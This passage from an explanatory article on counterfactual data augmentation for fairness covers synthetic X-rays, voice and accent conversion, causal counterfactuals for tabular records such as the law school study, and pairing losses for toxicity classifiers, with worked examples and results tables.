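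The team then trained detectors on CheXpert with a tenth of the labels and tested them on MIMIC, a set of X-rays from a second hospital. The age column compares the best- and worst-served of five age groups.

| Copies added | Accuracy (%) | AUC (%) | Gap between sexes (points) | AUC gap between age groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.62 | 87.29 | 2.14 | 8.67 |
| Deterministic | 75.18 | 89.05 | 1.96 | 6.22 |
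| Undirected | 76.52 | 89.42 | 2.02 | 7.74 |
| Causal | 76.41 | 89.67 | 1.94 | 6.67 |

All three kinds of copy improved accuracy. The gap between the sexes was already small and hardly changed, although sex was the attribute the team had rebalanced. The age gap shrank more. Undirected copies narrowed it least, probably because they made healthy patients younger and sick ones older, which strengthened the link between age and disease. Deterministic copies, which need no causal model, narrowed it most.

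A causal model can also be wrong. The researchers tested this on coloured digits, where they knew the true causes, by deliberately reversing the arrows in the causal graph. The causal method then did no better than the worse of the other two methods. They suggest using a simpler method when the graph is uncertain.

Using the generator to make entirely new X-rays sometimes worked better than using it to edit real ones. With the causal method, new images gave a slightly higher average AUC on CheXpert (82.3 percent) and a smaller age gap on MIMIC (5.19 points). Edited copies looked more realistic, but they were too alike when there were few labelled originals. In *FairGen* (2026), the original AUC was 0.71 for men and 0.76 for women, and synthetic chest X-rays raised the AUC for men to 0.74.

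However, groups with equal AUCs can still have different error rates. In one experiment, *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) adds a constant to every woman's score. The women's ranking among themselves stays the same, and so does their AUC, but more healthy women cross the threshold for a diagnosis. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports that, within a hospital, chest X-ray models had similar AUCs across racial groups but different false positive rates at the shared threshold. Developers who add synthetic X-rays should therefore compare error rates as well as AUCs.

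### Shifting the pitch of a voice

Pitch and formants do much to distinguish men's voices from women's. Pitch is how we hear a voice's fundamental frequency. Formants are the resonances of the throat and mouth, and they are generally higher in a shorter vocal tract. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *No Pitch Left Behind*, altered both when training speech recognizers on 504 hours of TED talks, in which men spoke about 70 percent of the segments.

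To make a man sound like a woman, their program finds the median pitch of the recording and draws a new median from a bell curve centred on 250 hertz. It then multiplies the whole pitch contour by the ratio of the new median to the old one. If the man's median is 125 hertz and the program draws 250, every pitch value doubles, so the rises and falls keep their pattern. The program also raises the formants by 20 percent, without changing the length of the recording. For the reverse change, it centres the curve on 140 hertz and lowers the formants by 20 percent. The words stay the same, so the original transcript still serves as the label.

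In the best version, the program altered half the recordings each time the model went through the data, choosing a male or female target at random. If the target matched the speaker's own gender, it shifted only the pitch. This brought the mix to about 60 percent male voices and 40 percent female. The team measured the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{words substituted} + \text{words omitted} + \text{words inserted}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

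On one set of talks, the recognizer's error rate fell from 8.51 to 7.67 percent for women and from 10.79 to 10.50 percent for men. On another, it fell from 8.72 to 8.10 percent for women and barely changed for men, from 6.59 to 6.62 percent. The gap between women and men narrowed only on the second set. On the first, the recognizer already made fewer errors on women's speech, perhaps because more of the men had foreign accents, and the treatment widened the gap from 2.28 to 2.83 points.

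Both changes to the voice helped reduce errors. On the first set, women's error rate was 7.98 percent when the program shifted pitch but not formants. When it also kept every voice within its own gender's pitch range, the rate was 8.46 percent, almost as high as without treatment. The largest gains came at pitches that were rare in the training data, including the range where men's and women's voices overlap.

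### Why accent gains do not spread

Voice conversion makes a recording sound like another speaker while keeping the words. Lin and colleagues describe a speech recognizer trained with a pairing loss on recordings and copies converted to a different gender, age or level of education. Conventional voice conversion keeps the accent, so it doesn't produce counterfactual pairs for accent. Researchers who converted non-native Dutch speech to new voices did get useful training data, with the same accents in more voices.

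Changing the accent of a recording requires changing the pronunciation. In *Synthetic Cross-accent Data Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Klumpp, Chitkara and colleagues (2023) trained a converter that separates what a speaker says from how the voice sounds. It combines the predicted letters with a code for the target accent, and takes the voice, rhythm and intonation from the original recording. They converted American speech into seven accents, producing 53 hours of each, and trained speech recognizers on a mix of 80 percent real and 20 percent converted speech. The table gives word error rates before and after adding all seven accents.

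| Test speech | Recognizer trained from scratch | Recognizer pre-trained on native speech |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic accent | 24.7 → 23.4 | 26.9 → 29.4 |
| Hindi accent | 23.5 → 22.4 | 26.9 → 28.0 |
| Mandarin accent | 33.9 → 32.2 | 34.2 → 37.3 |
| European accents, mostly not in training | 37.9 → 37.6 | 43.4 → 43.1 |

The first recognizer improved a little on the accents it was trained on and hardly at all on the European ones. An accent is largely a set of substitutions that depends on the sounds of the speaker's first language, so training on Mandarin speakers' English helps little with Polish speakers' English. The converted speech also kept its American rhythm, so it reproduced only part of each accent.

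Even the gains on familiar accents may be partly specific to a few people. The test corpus had four speakers per accent, and Klumpp and colleagues had also trained the converter on it. When they tried to teach a model accents from the recordings, it mostly learned to tell the speakers apart. Another difficulty with the European test was that its recordings, from the European Parliament, used vocabulary the recognizers had not learned.

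The second recognizer got worse on all three accents used in training. Klumpp and colleagues suspect that it needed accented speech in pre-training, which had used only recordings of native speakers. Developers should therefore test converted speech with the recognizer they plan to use, and on real speakers whose recordings were not used to train the converter.

### Checking the edits

A classifier can check whether the attribute changed. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o label a subset of their edited photographs, and its labels matched the intended race and gender in 97.9 percent of cases. But the classifier may share the image editor's stereotypes, so a high score can also mean that the edits exaggerated stereotypical features.

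To check for unintended changes, Chen and colleagues compared each edited photograph with its original, pixel by pixel. The average difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. This method detects a new background, but developers need separate measurements of expression and age to detect an altered smile or an older face. A similar check for speech would compare the transcript, speaking rate and pauses. Lin and colleagues warn that voice conversion often alters rhythm and speed as well as the intended attribute.

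Editing also leaves traces, such as smoother skin or a metallic sound. If an auditor compares an original with an edited copy, those traces may affect the model's output. Auditors can reduce this risk by comparing two copies that have both gone through the editor, one with the person's race or gender changed and one with it kept the same.

People still need to check the edited images and recordings. Jung and colleagues asked five annotators to judge each edited face, and only 230 of 720 edits in one dataset and 144 of 632 in another passed. A separate panel then checked the remaining edits. Developers should count rejections separately for each group, because an editing tool that fails more often on dark-skinned faces will leave fewer of them in the final data. For accents, the judges should include people who speak with the accent, since others may accept a caricature.

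Consent needs a separate check because people are often still recognizable after editing. Agreeing to a voice recording does not necessarily mean agreeing to changes in the voice's apparent gender or ethnicity. Lin and colleagues say that such conversions go beyond what consent for speech collections usually covers. For new recordings, the developer can describe the planned edits on the consent form and let people refuse them separately. For an existing collection, the developer should check whether the original terms cover such edits and, if they do not, ask those people for consent or leave them out.

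Using wholly synthetic faces and voices avoids altering images or recordings of a particular person, and Lin and colleagues see consent as one reason speech researchers are moving towards them. But the models that generate them are trained on photographs or recordings of real people, who may not have consented to this use. Synthetic images of people can also offend. Ramaswamy and colleagues illustrated their method with glasses because pictures that change gender or race can reinforce harmful stereotypes. Developers can show edited examples to people from the groups depicted before publishing them.

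## Changing records in a table of personal data

Changing the protected attribute in a record means editing one cell. Deciding which other values in the row should change is harder, because a person's sex or race may have affected their income, job title, address and credit history. A plain flip changes only the protected attribute, while a causal counterfactual also changes the values that the attribute affected.

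Suppose a person's income in thousands is

$$X = 30 + 10A + U$$

where $A$ is 1 for members of a better-paid group and 0 for everyone else, and $U$ is everything else that affects income, such as skill and hours worked. Take someone outside the group who earns 42. A plain flip sets $A$ to 1 and leaves the income at 42. But a member of the better-paid group who earns 42 has a $U$ of only 2, while this person has a $U$ of 12. The flipped record therefore describes someone less skilled or working fewer hours.

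Flipping only the attribute still shows whether a lender treats two otherwise identical files differently, which may be all an auditor wants to know. The two methods produce the same copy if the attribute affects no other column.

### Infer, set, recompute

Kusner and colleagues compute a causal counterfactual in three steps, which they take from Pearl's work:

1. Infer the background factors from the record. Here $U = 42 - 30 = 12$.
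2. Set the attribute to its new value, $A = 1$.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the attribute. The income becomes $30 + 10 + 12 = 52$.

With more columns, the third step follows the arrows of the causal model. Suppose savings are half of income, plus a background factor $V$, and this person has savings of 25. Then $V = 25 - 21 = 4$, and the copy has savings of $26 + 4 = 30$. Age stays the same because it doesn't depend on the attribute. Resolving variables, through which the developer has decided to let the attribute have an influence, also keep their original values.

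A yes-or-no column doesn't reveal its background factor exactly. Suppose that 60 percent of one group and 80 percent of another have a job, and that a person would rank the same in employability in either group. An unemployed member of the first group is in its bottom 40 percent. Only the bottom 20 percent of the second group are unemployed, so the person's counterfactual copy there has a job with probability one half. Kusner and colleagues therefore draw several possible values of the background factors for each person and train on all of them.

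### What a model learns from each kind of copy

Suppose loan officers score applicants by the rule $Y = U + 4A$, which gives members of the better-paid group four undeserved points. Half the applicants belong to that group, and $U$ is 2 for half of each group and 12 for the other half. A developer trains a model to predict the scores using counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which gives each copy the original's label. With enough data, a flexible model that minimizes squared error will predict, for each applicant, the average label of the training records with the same input values.

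After plain flips, every record with income $x$ appears once with $A = 0$ and once with $A = 1$, with the same label. The two versions therefore have the same average label, and the model learns

$$f(x, a) = E[Y \mid X = x]$$

The model would have learned the same thing if the developer had deleted the column for $A$. It ignores the attribute but still uses income, which is a proxy for $A$.

A causal copy has the same $U$ as its original. If the record reveals $U$, then the training records with given values of $x$ and $a$ are the originals with background factor $u$ in group $a$, plus the copies of people with the same $u$ in the other group. If $U$ is also independent of $A$, these two kinds of record occur in proportion to the sizes of the groups, whatever the value of $u$. The model learns

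$$f(x, a) = P(A{=}a)\,E[Y \mid u, a] + P(A{=}1{-}a)\,E[Y \mid u, 1{-}a]$$

Swapping $a$ and $1-a$ only changes the order of the two terms, so the prediction depends on $u$ alone. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* that no counterfactually fair predictor is more accurate than this one under the same two assumptions. They also proved that training on correct copies leads to this predictor.

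| $A$ | $U$ | Income | Officers' score | Prediction after plain flips | Prediction after causal copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 32 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 12 | 42 | 12 | 9 | 14 |
| 1 | 2 | 42 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 52 | 16 | 16 | 14 |

With plain flips, an applicant with a $U$ of 12 gets a prediction of 9 in one group and 16 in the other. With causal copies, the same applicant gets 14 in both. The average squared error is 4.5 with plain flips and 4 with causal copies. The fair predictor is more accurate here because it uses the attribute to work out $U$, but it can easily be less accurate in other cases.

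The copies need to keep the original labels. If the developer also recomputed the officers' scores, the applicant with a score of 12 would get a copy with a score of 16. The copies would then follow the officers' rule exactly, and the model would learn to award the four extra points.

These results describe an ideal model with unlimited data. In *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023) point out that earlier methods of training on counterfactual copies don't guarantee perfect counterfactual fairness. They give the model only inputs that are the same for both versions of a person, such as $U$ and the average of the two incomes. That average is 47 for the person above, whichever version we start from. The predictions for the two versions then match, provided the causal model is right. However, the developer has to compute a counterfactual for every new applicant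 as well as for the training data.

Small errors in the copies do limited harm if the model responds smoothly to its inputs. Zhou and colleagues studied a predictor that averages a model's outputs for the two versions of a person. If the model's output changes by at most 0.2 points per thousand of income, and the counterfactual incomes are off by at most 5 thousand, the remaining average gap is at most 1 point under their result.

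### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and the score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affected both earlier grades and LSAT scores, so a fair predictor could not use those grades or scores directly.

Their first causal graph adds an unobserved factor called knowledge, which is independent of race and sex. In the graph, knowledge, race and sex all affect earlier grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. They estimated each student's knowledge from the record and used only that estimate to predict first-year grades.

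Their other fair model treats each score as the sum of an effect of race, an effect of sex and a remainder. The remainder is how far the student's score is above or below the score the model predicts for someone of that race and sex. The predictor uses the remainders from both the earlier grades and the LSAT score.

| Inputs to the predictor | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
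| Earlier grades and LSAT score | 0.894 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Remainders | 0.918 |

These differences matter more than they appear to, because even the full set of features doesn't predict first-year grades well. In *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023) used data on 20,412 of these students and included a predictor that gives everyone the same grade. Its error was 0.952, compared with 0.896 for all features and 0.932 for the fair predictor based on knowledge. The fair predictor therefore lost about two-thirds of the improvement that using all features gave over the constant prediction.

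To check the two ordinary predictors for fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the graph with knowledge was true and used it to generate versions of the same students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions of both models, though less for the model without race and sex than for the one that used all features. Changing sex made little difference to either model's predictions, because sex had a weak effect on the scores in the fitted graph.

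This check doesn't show whether the graph is right. Kusner and colleagues defend it by saying that researchers normally test causal methods in simulations that satisfy the methods' assumptions, to see how the methods perform with limited data. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but a law school would also need reasons to believe the graph.

The remainders also raise a legal question. Two students with the same grades and LSAT score can get different predictions because of their race. An employer who treated employment tests this way would come close to making the score adjustments that Title VII bans.

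### Keeping a person's rank

If experts can draw the arrows but not write the equations, a developer can use fairadapt, a package for the programming language R. It estimates the effects from the data and assumes that people would keep their rank if they belonged to the other group.

For example, suppose a developer wants to adapt university applicants' records to a world in which everyone is female. A man whose school grades are better than those of 70 percent of the men gets grades better than those of 70 percent of the women. The package then ranks his admission test score among men with his original grades and gives him the score with the same rank among women with his new grades. It adjusts the label in the same way. Recomputing labels does no harm here because everyone ends up in the same group, leaving no favoured group for a model to learn from.

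In the package's demonstration on synthetic admissions data, adaptation reduced the gap between the sexes' average scores from 0.70 to 0.08, as intended. But nobody can check whether real men would have kept their rank if they had been women. The package also handles only attributes with two values, so a developer with five racial groups has to merge them or adapt them in pairs.

### Learning the changes from the data

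Ma and colleagues built CLAIRE, a method for data without a known causal graph. One neural network compresses each record, excluding the attribute, into a short list of numbers. A second network rebuilds the record from those numbers and the attribute, and training penalizes any trace of the attribute in the numbers. To make a counterfactual, CLAIRE gives the second network the same numbers with a different attribute. In the income example, the numbers should represent $U$, so the rebuilt income would be 52.

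CLAIRE then trains a predictor to form similar internal representations of the original and the copy. A further penalty discourages the predictor from relying on relationships that differ between groups.

On the law school data, CLAIRE's error was about 0.91, the same as for a predictor that omitted race. Ma and colleagues also measured how far the distribution of predictions moved when race changed, and found a distance of 10.1 for the predictor without race and 0.02 for CLAIRE. On Adult, the standard income dataset, CLAIRE's accuracy was about 78 percent, compared with 80.9 percent for the predictor without race. A fair predictor built on a given causal graph reached 74.5 percent, no better than giving everyone the same answer.

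To measure fairness, however, Ma and colleagues had to assume that causal graphs from earlier research were true. They acknowledge that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model. CLAIRE replaces the graph with general assumptions, including that the label depends on its direct causes in the same way in every group. Prejudiced labels can violate this assumption. For example, the loan officers above give different scores to people with the same $U$.

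A developer may not need a generator for every attribute. *TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) first measures how much information the attribute shares with each of the other columns. If the amount is below a threshold, it flips the attribute and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. Otherwise it uses a pair of networks similar to CLAIRE's. Dahal and Kacker counted a copy as valid if it fitted patterns found in the data and no competing method produced a closer copy that also fitted. TabChange had a higher share of valid copies than two other generators in 8 of 11 tests, but did very badly in some of the others. When changing sex in US health coverage records, it produced valid copies for 1.5 percent of people, compared with 97.4 percent for the best competitor.

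Closeness to the original record is a questionable measure of a counterfactual, because a plain flip is always as close as possible. By that measure, an income of 42 scores better than the correct answer of 52. Checking columns one at a time can also miss a proxy made up of several weak clues, as in the résumés where hobbies and activities revealed gender only in combination. On German credit records, Dahal and Kacker's test found only weak links between sex and the other columns, so the program used plain flips. Only 45 percent of those copies fitted the patterns in the data, compared with 85 percent of the copies from one of the generators.

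### Matching real people

A developer can look for a similar person in the other group instead of inventing a record. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) match each loan applicant with the person from the other group who has the same label and the most similar finances. They leave out features such as postcodes when measuring similarity, and can use a distance limit to reject poor matches. Every match is a real record, so it can't combine values in a way that never occurs.

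They trained models to give each feature a similar weight for both members of a pair. On German credit data, the larger of the gaps between men and women in true and false positive rates fell from 0.210 to 0.018, and the AUC fell from 0.735 to 0.693. On Adult, the gap fell from 0.124 to 0.062 and the AUC from 0.907 to 0.876. But the training also penalized unequal error rates directly, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from matching.

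Popoola and Sheppard don't claim that their matches are causal counterfactuals. In the income example, matching on income pairs a person outside the better-paid group whose $U$ is 12 with a member of that group whose $U$ is 2, as a plain flip does. Matching on the label can also hide prejudice. If officers marked one group down, its members had to be better applicants to get the same label, but the method treats them as equal to the applicants they are matched with.

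Matching is also useful for social networks, where flipping a person's attribute leaves their friends unchanged. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (Wo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used data on 66,569 users of a social network, with region as the protected attribute. If two connected users came from the same region, the method replaced one with a similar user from another region. The average number of connections to people from another region rose from 0.73 to 8.13. Combined with a penalty for revealing the region, this cut the gap in positive predictions from 3.75 to 0.67 percentage points with no loss of accuracy.

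### Asking a language model to fill in the changes

A language model is trained on a lot of text about how race, sex, work and health are related, so it may be able to guess which columns should change. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) gave Llama 3 a person's record and asked what the record would contain if the person's race were different. They instructed it to change only columns that race could plausibly affect, and to avoid stereotypes. They used a small version with 8 billion parameters, which let them keep children's health records on their own computer.

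The generated records were checked against a causal graph that an algorithm learned from each dataset. Records that contradicted the graph were discarded, which removed 32 percent of those for children with suspected urinary infections and 23 percent of those for criminal defendants. A newer language model might do better, but some of the contradictions may come from errors in the graphs, because the algorithm assumes linear effects and no hidden common causes.

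They then used the pairs to find how race changed the internal activity of a prediction model, and shifted that activity to counteract the change. The results below use one strength of this correction and each dataset's own pairs. The counterfactual gap is the average difference in predicted probability between an original and its copy.

| Data | Pairs | Change in counterfactual gap | Change in accuracy |
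|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infections | Plain flips | −0.154 | −0.055 |
| Urinary infections | Generated records | −0.021 | None |
| Criminal defendants | Plain flips | +0.165 | −0.025, not significant |
| Criminal defendants | Generated records | −0.046 | −0.006, not significant |

The generated records gave smaller but more dependable improvements. Anderson and colleagues suspect that plain flips create unrealistic records, so the correction responds partly to their unrealistic features instead of to race. The comparison doesn't settle this, because only 271 generated pairs remained for the children, and the filter applied only to generated records.

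A reviewer should look at which columns the language model changes and in which direction. If the model usually adds previous offences when it changes a defendant's race to Black, the copies reflect either a real effect of policing or a stereotype, and the reviewer can't tell which from the records alone.

### Different models that fit the same data

The main weakness of causal counterfactuals is that the data can't fully test the causal model behind them. Suppose incomes follow a bell curve centered on 30 in one group and an equally wide one centered on 40 in the other. At least three causal models fit these data, and they give different counterfactuals for a person in the lower-paid group who earns 42.

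- The same factors raise income equally in both groups, so the person would earn 52.
- Unrelated factors determine income in each group, so the person could earn almost anything, with an average of 40.
- The factors that raise income in one group lower it by the same amount in the other, so the person would earn $40 - 12 = 28$.

More data won't help us choose, because we never see the same person's income in both groups. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random would only reproduce the two bell curves. The third account is far-fetched, but the second could be partly true if the groups tend to enter different occupations that reward different skills.

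Methods without an explicit causal model still require a choice between these accounts. Fairadapt produces 52 because it assumes that people keep their rank. CLAIRE requires hidden numbers that contain no information about the attribute, but both the first and third accounts can meet that requirement, so its result depends partly on how the networks are built and trained.

Mistakes in the graph's arrows can also make a predictor unfair. In an example from Ma and colleagues, race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects which car a person buys. A developer who reverses the last arrow will think that race has no effect on the car and will use the car to predict salary. When Ma and colleagues simulated an error of this kind, the wrong graph reduced the predictor's error from 1.34 to 1.30 but increased the distance between predictions for different groups from 3.07 to 3.79,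 so better accuracy is not evidence that the graph is right.

An error that looks minor in the data as a whole can do most of its harm to a minority. Another simulation left out an arrow that mattered mainly for two small groups, each with 5 percent of the people. The distance between predictions for the two largest groups rose only from 1.10 to 1.24, but the distance between the largest group and one of the small ones rose from 2.55 to 3.62.

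Some parts of a model can be tested. For example, the equation $X = 30 + 10A + U$, with $U$ independent of $A$, can't be right if income varies much more in one group than in the other. Kusner and colleagues recommend running such tests, treating the rest as conjecture, and revising the model when someone measures a previously hidden variable.

They also show how much a modeller can put into a single hidden factor. To analyse 38,609 police stops of men in New York, they used a factor called "criminality", which affects whether officers search, use force or make an arrest, and which they assumed to be independent of race. They say the model is only an illustration and don't claim a solid theoretical basis for it. A city that adopted it would need a much better reason to believe that the factor measured crime and not, for example, how suspicious a man looked to the police.

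### Satisfying several models at once

Kusner and colleagues reply that a developer doesn't have to choose a single causal model. If several are plausible, the developer can require that a person and their counterfactual version receive approximately equal predictions under each model. They develop this method in a separate paper.

In the income example, suppose the prediction is $c + wX + vA$, where the model learns $c$, $w$ and $v$. Under the first account, switching groups adds 10 to everyone's income, so the prediction changes by $10w + v$. Setting $v = -10w$ makes the predictor fair, however much weight $w$ it gives to income.

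Under the third account, the income of a person with background factor $U$ changes from $30 + U$ to $40 - U$. With $v = -10w$, the prediction changes by $-2wU$. The predictor is exactly fair under both accounts only if $w = 0$, which means it ignores income. If we allow a difference of up to 1 point for anyone with a $U$ between −12 and 12, $w$ can be at most 1/24, or about 0.04 points per thousand of income.

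Each additional model can therefore make the predictor less useful, and the method protects people only if one of the chosen models is close to the truth. It makes sense to include models that subject experts would defend and leave out those that are merely possible, such as the third account. A developer can ask several experts to draw the graph independently, then make copies from each version. If the copies are nearly the same, it hardly matters which expert is right. If they differ widely, the experts should discuss the arrows that cause the differences before anyone trains a model on the copies.

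## Training a model on the pairs

Once the copies have passed review, a developer can add them to the originals, train on the copies alone, or replace a random half of the originals with their copies. These options change only the training data. A pairing loss also changes the training objective, by penalizing the model when it gives different outputs for the two members of a pair.

### Which versions to keep

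*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls training two-sided if the model gets both members of each pair, and one-sided if it gets only the altered copies. The table applies these options to the earlier example, in which raters marked as toxic 60 of 100 comments with term A and 10 of 100 with term B.

| Training data | Toxic, with term A | Toxic, with term B |
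|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Originals and altered copies (two-sided) | 70 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Altered copies only (one-sided) | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Random half swapped (substitution) | About 35 of 100 | About 35 of 100 |

The altered copies alone reverse the bias, so a model trained on them from scratch would learn that term B is the toxic one. One-sided training makes more sense as a short extra phase for a model that has already learned the original bias. Webster and colleagues tried this on public language models. It changed the models more than two-sided training did, but sometimes so much that they linked occupations with the opposite gender from before.

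Substitution balances the two terms only on average. In this set of 200 comments, the difference between the two toxicity rates would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. In a set of 20,000 it would be about 0.7 points, so substitution is better suited to large collections.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues, who proposed substitution, compared it with two-sided training by measuring how strongly word embeddings linked men with science and women with art, among other stereotypes. Substitution gave the less biased result in 80 percent of comparisons, excluding one test on which the methods did equally well, though many of the differences could have been due to chance. Substitution was also faster because it keeps the text the same length. Duplicating a text for gender, then race, then age would make it eight times as long, even with only two values for each attribute.

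### How a pairing loss works

Garg and colleagues train a classifier to minimize

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\lvert g(x) - g(x')\rvert$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted probability that comment $x$ is toxic, and $J$ is the ordinary loss, which grows as that probability moves away from the label $y$. The second sum is the pairing loss. It compares each comment with copies $x'$ that contain a different identity term, though in practice the program draws one random copy at a time. The comparison uses the logit $g$, the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.98 has a logit of 3.9, and 0.02 has a logit of −3.9.

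The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a difference within a pair matters compared with a wrong prediction. An ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02, so their logits differ by 7.8. With a weight of 1, that difference adds 7.8 to the total loss, twice the 3.9 from misclassifying the first sentence. With a weight of 0.05, it adds only 0.4. A weight of 0 is ordinary training, and a very large weight makes the model ignore identity terms even where they change the meaning.

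The copy doesn't need a label, because the pairing loss only compares the model's outputs. Developers can therefore also use pairs made from unlabelled text, which they can't do with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA).

### The comparison by Garg and colleagues

The best-known comparison of these methods used 160,000 Wikipedia comments and 50 identity terms. Garg and colleagues trained small neural networks with ordinary training, blindness (replacing every listed identity term with the same placeholder), CDA and a pairing loss. They used 35 of the terms in training and held back 12 others to see whether the benefits carried over to them. They used the remaining three, which were two-word phrases, only in testing. They measured fairness on comments from another forum, where people mention identity groups more often, and averaged ten training runs for each method.

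The first two columns of results show the counterfactual gap on short non-toxic comments. The last two show how much the model's true positive rate (the share of toxic comments it correctly recognizes) and true negative rate (the share of harmless comments it correctly recognizes) differ on average between identity terms.

| Method | Gap, trained terms | Gap, unseen terms | True positive gap | True negative gap |
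|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| CDA | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Pairing loss, weight 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Pairing loss, weight 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
| Pairing loss, weight 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

CDA barely reduced the gap on the trained terms, while a pairing loss with a weight of 1 almost removed it. None of the methods helped much with unseen terms, where the best result was 0.076.

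Blindness removes the gap on listed terms by design, but the model learns to associate the placeholder with toxicity. The toxicity score for "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.61, the same as for the sentences about gay, Jewish and Muslim people. "Some people are Christian" scored only 0.16 because "Christian" was one of the unseen terms. With the strongest pairing loss, all five sentences scored 0.13 or 0.14.

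Overall accuracy was similar for every method, with AUCs between 0.962 and 0.964, but that figure covers all comments, including those that don't mention a group. On comments that do mention one, the models with smaller counterfactual gaps recognized more harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. The strongest pairing loss widened the true positive gap from 0.082 to 0.112. The model trained with it caught 20 toxic comments that the ordinary model had missed, but missed 83 that the ordinary model had caught. Only 27 of those 83 belonged to asymmetric pairs, so even a perfect filter for such pairs might not have prevented most of the new errors.

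The weakest pairing loss did comparatively well, halving the counterfactual gap on trained terms and slightly narrowing both gaps between groups. To reduce both kinds of gap together, some researchers also train a model to imitate a teacher model.

*The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023), which applied CDA and two other methods during fine-tuning, argues that debiasing affects performance on ordinary tasks more than people think. Developers should measure accuracy separately on items that mention the groups concerned, because an average over all items can hide a loss on these.

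### Why copies alone can leave a gap

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) would be sufficient, because the altered words would no longer help predict the label. In practice, training stops well before that point, and the ordinary loss does little to remove the last differences between the model's predictions for the two examples in a pair.

Suppose a classifier scores the two versions of a harmless comment at 0.01 and 0.15. The ordinary loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so the two versions contribute 0.010 and 0.163. Changing both scores to their average, 0.08, would reduce the total by only 0.006. A pairing loss with a weight of 1 adds 2.9, the difference between the logits of −4.6 and −1.7.

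In Garg and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with CDA still scored "Some people are gay" at 0.82 and "Some people are straight" at 0.11. CDA increased the gap from 0.180 to 0.226 on harmless sentences built from templates, but reduced it from 0.061 to 0.022 on toxic ones.

The pairing loss closed the gap by making the model's internal representations of identity terms more alike. Their average cosine similarity was 0.25 after ordinary training and 0.87 with the strongest pairing loss. A similarity of 1 means that two representations point in the same direction.

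The pairing loss also affects sentences that were never in a pair. When the team applied it only to non-toxic comments, with a weight of 1, the counterfactual gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Without that filter, the gap fell to 0.010. Leaving asymmetric pairs out of the loss therefore does not guarantee that the model will keep treating the two sentences in each pair differently. The training data should also include correctly labelled examples of asymmetric pairs, and the developer should test the finished model on such pairs.

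A better filter can avoid some of the loss in performance. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues applied a pairing loss only to swaps that GPT-2 found plausible, F1 on the Stormfront posts rose from 78.5 to 82.0, whereas blindness cut it to 70.9. The average difference between the logits of paired template sentences fell from 1.16 to 0.53 with the pairing loss. However, F1 also rose to 80.6 when they replaced the group's name with a random word, so part of the improvement may have little to do with social groups.

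### Penalties for data without pairs

Sometimes a developer knows which group each item concerns but has no reliable way to alter it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, propose penalties that compare whole groups instead of pairs. Let $Z$ be the attribute, $Y$ the label, and $D$ a measure of how far apart two distributions of scores are:

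$$\text{marginal: } D\big(P(f \mid Z{=}0),\, P(f \mid Z{=}1)\big)$$

$$\text{conditional: } \sum_{y} D\big(P(f \mid Z{=}0, Y{=}y),\, P(f \mid Z{=}1, Y{=}y)\big)$$

The marginal penalty pushes the model towards demographic parity, and the conditional penalty pushes it towards equalized odds. The right penalty depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

A biography mentions operations because its subject is a surgeon, so the label causes the text. If most surgeons in the data are men, a classifier that ignores gender will still predict "surgeon" more often for men. The marginal penalty would wrongly raise this classifier's loss, but the conditional penalty would not, because it compares male surgeons with female surgeons.

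When readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the text causes the label. Suppose the model should ignore whether a review is positive, but book reviews are more positive than others and people who buy books vote more generously. A negative review with many votes is then less likely to be about a book, so it probably had to be better written to get those votes. A classifier that relies only on writing quality will score helpful negative reviews higher than helpful positive ones, and the conditional penalty would wrongly penalize that difference. The marginal penalty is correct here, as long as positive and negative reviews are equally well written overall.

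The right penalty can depend on how the data were collected. If the attribute and label are linked only because of which items entered the dataset, the conditional penalty can be right even when the text causes the label.

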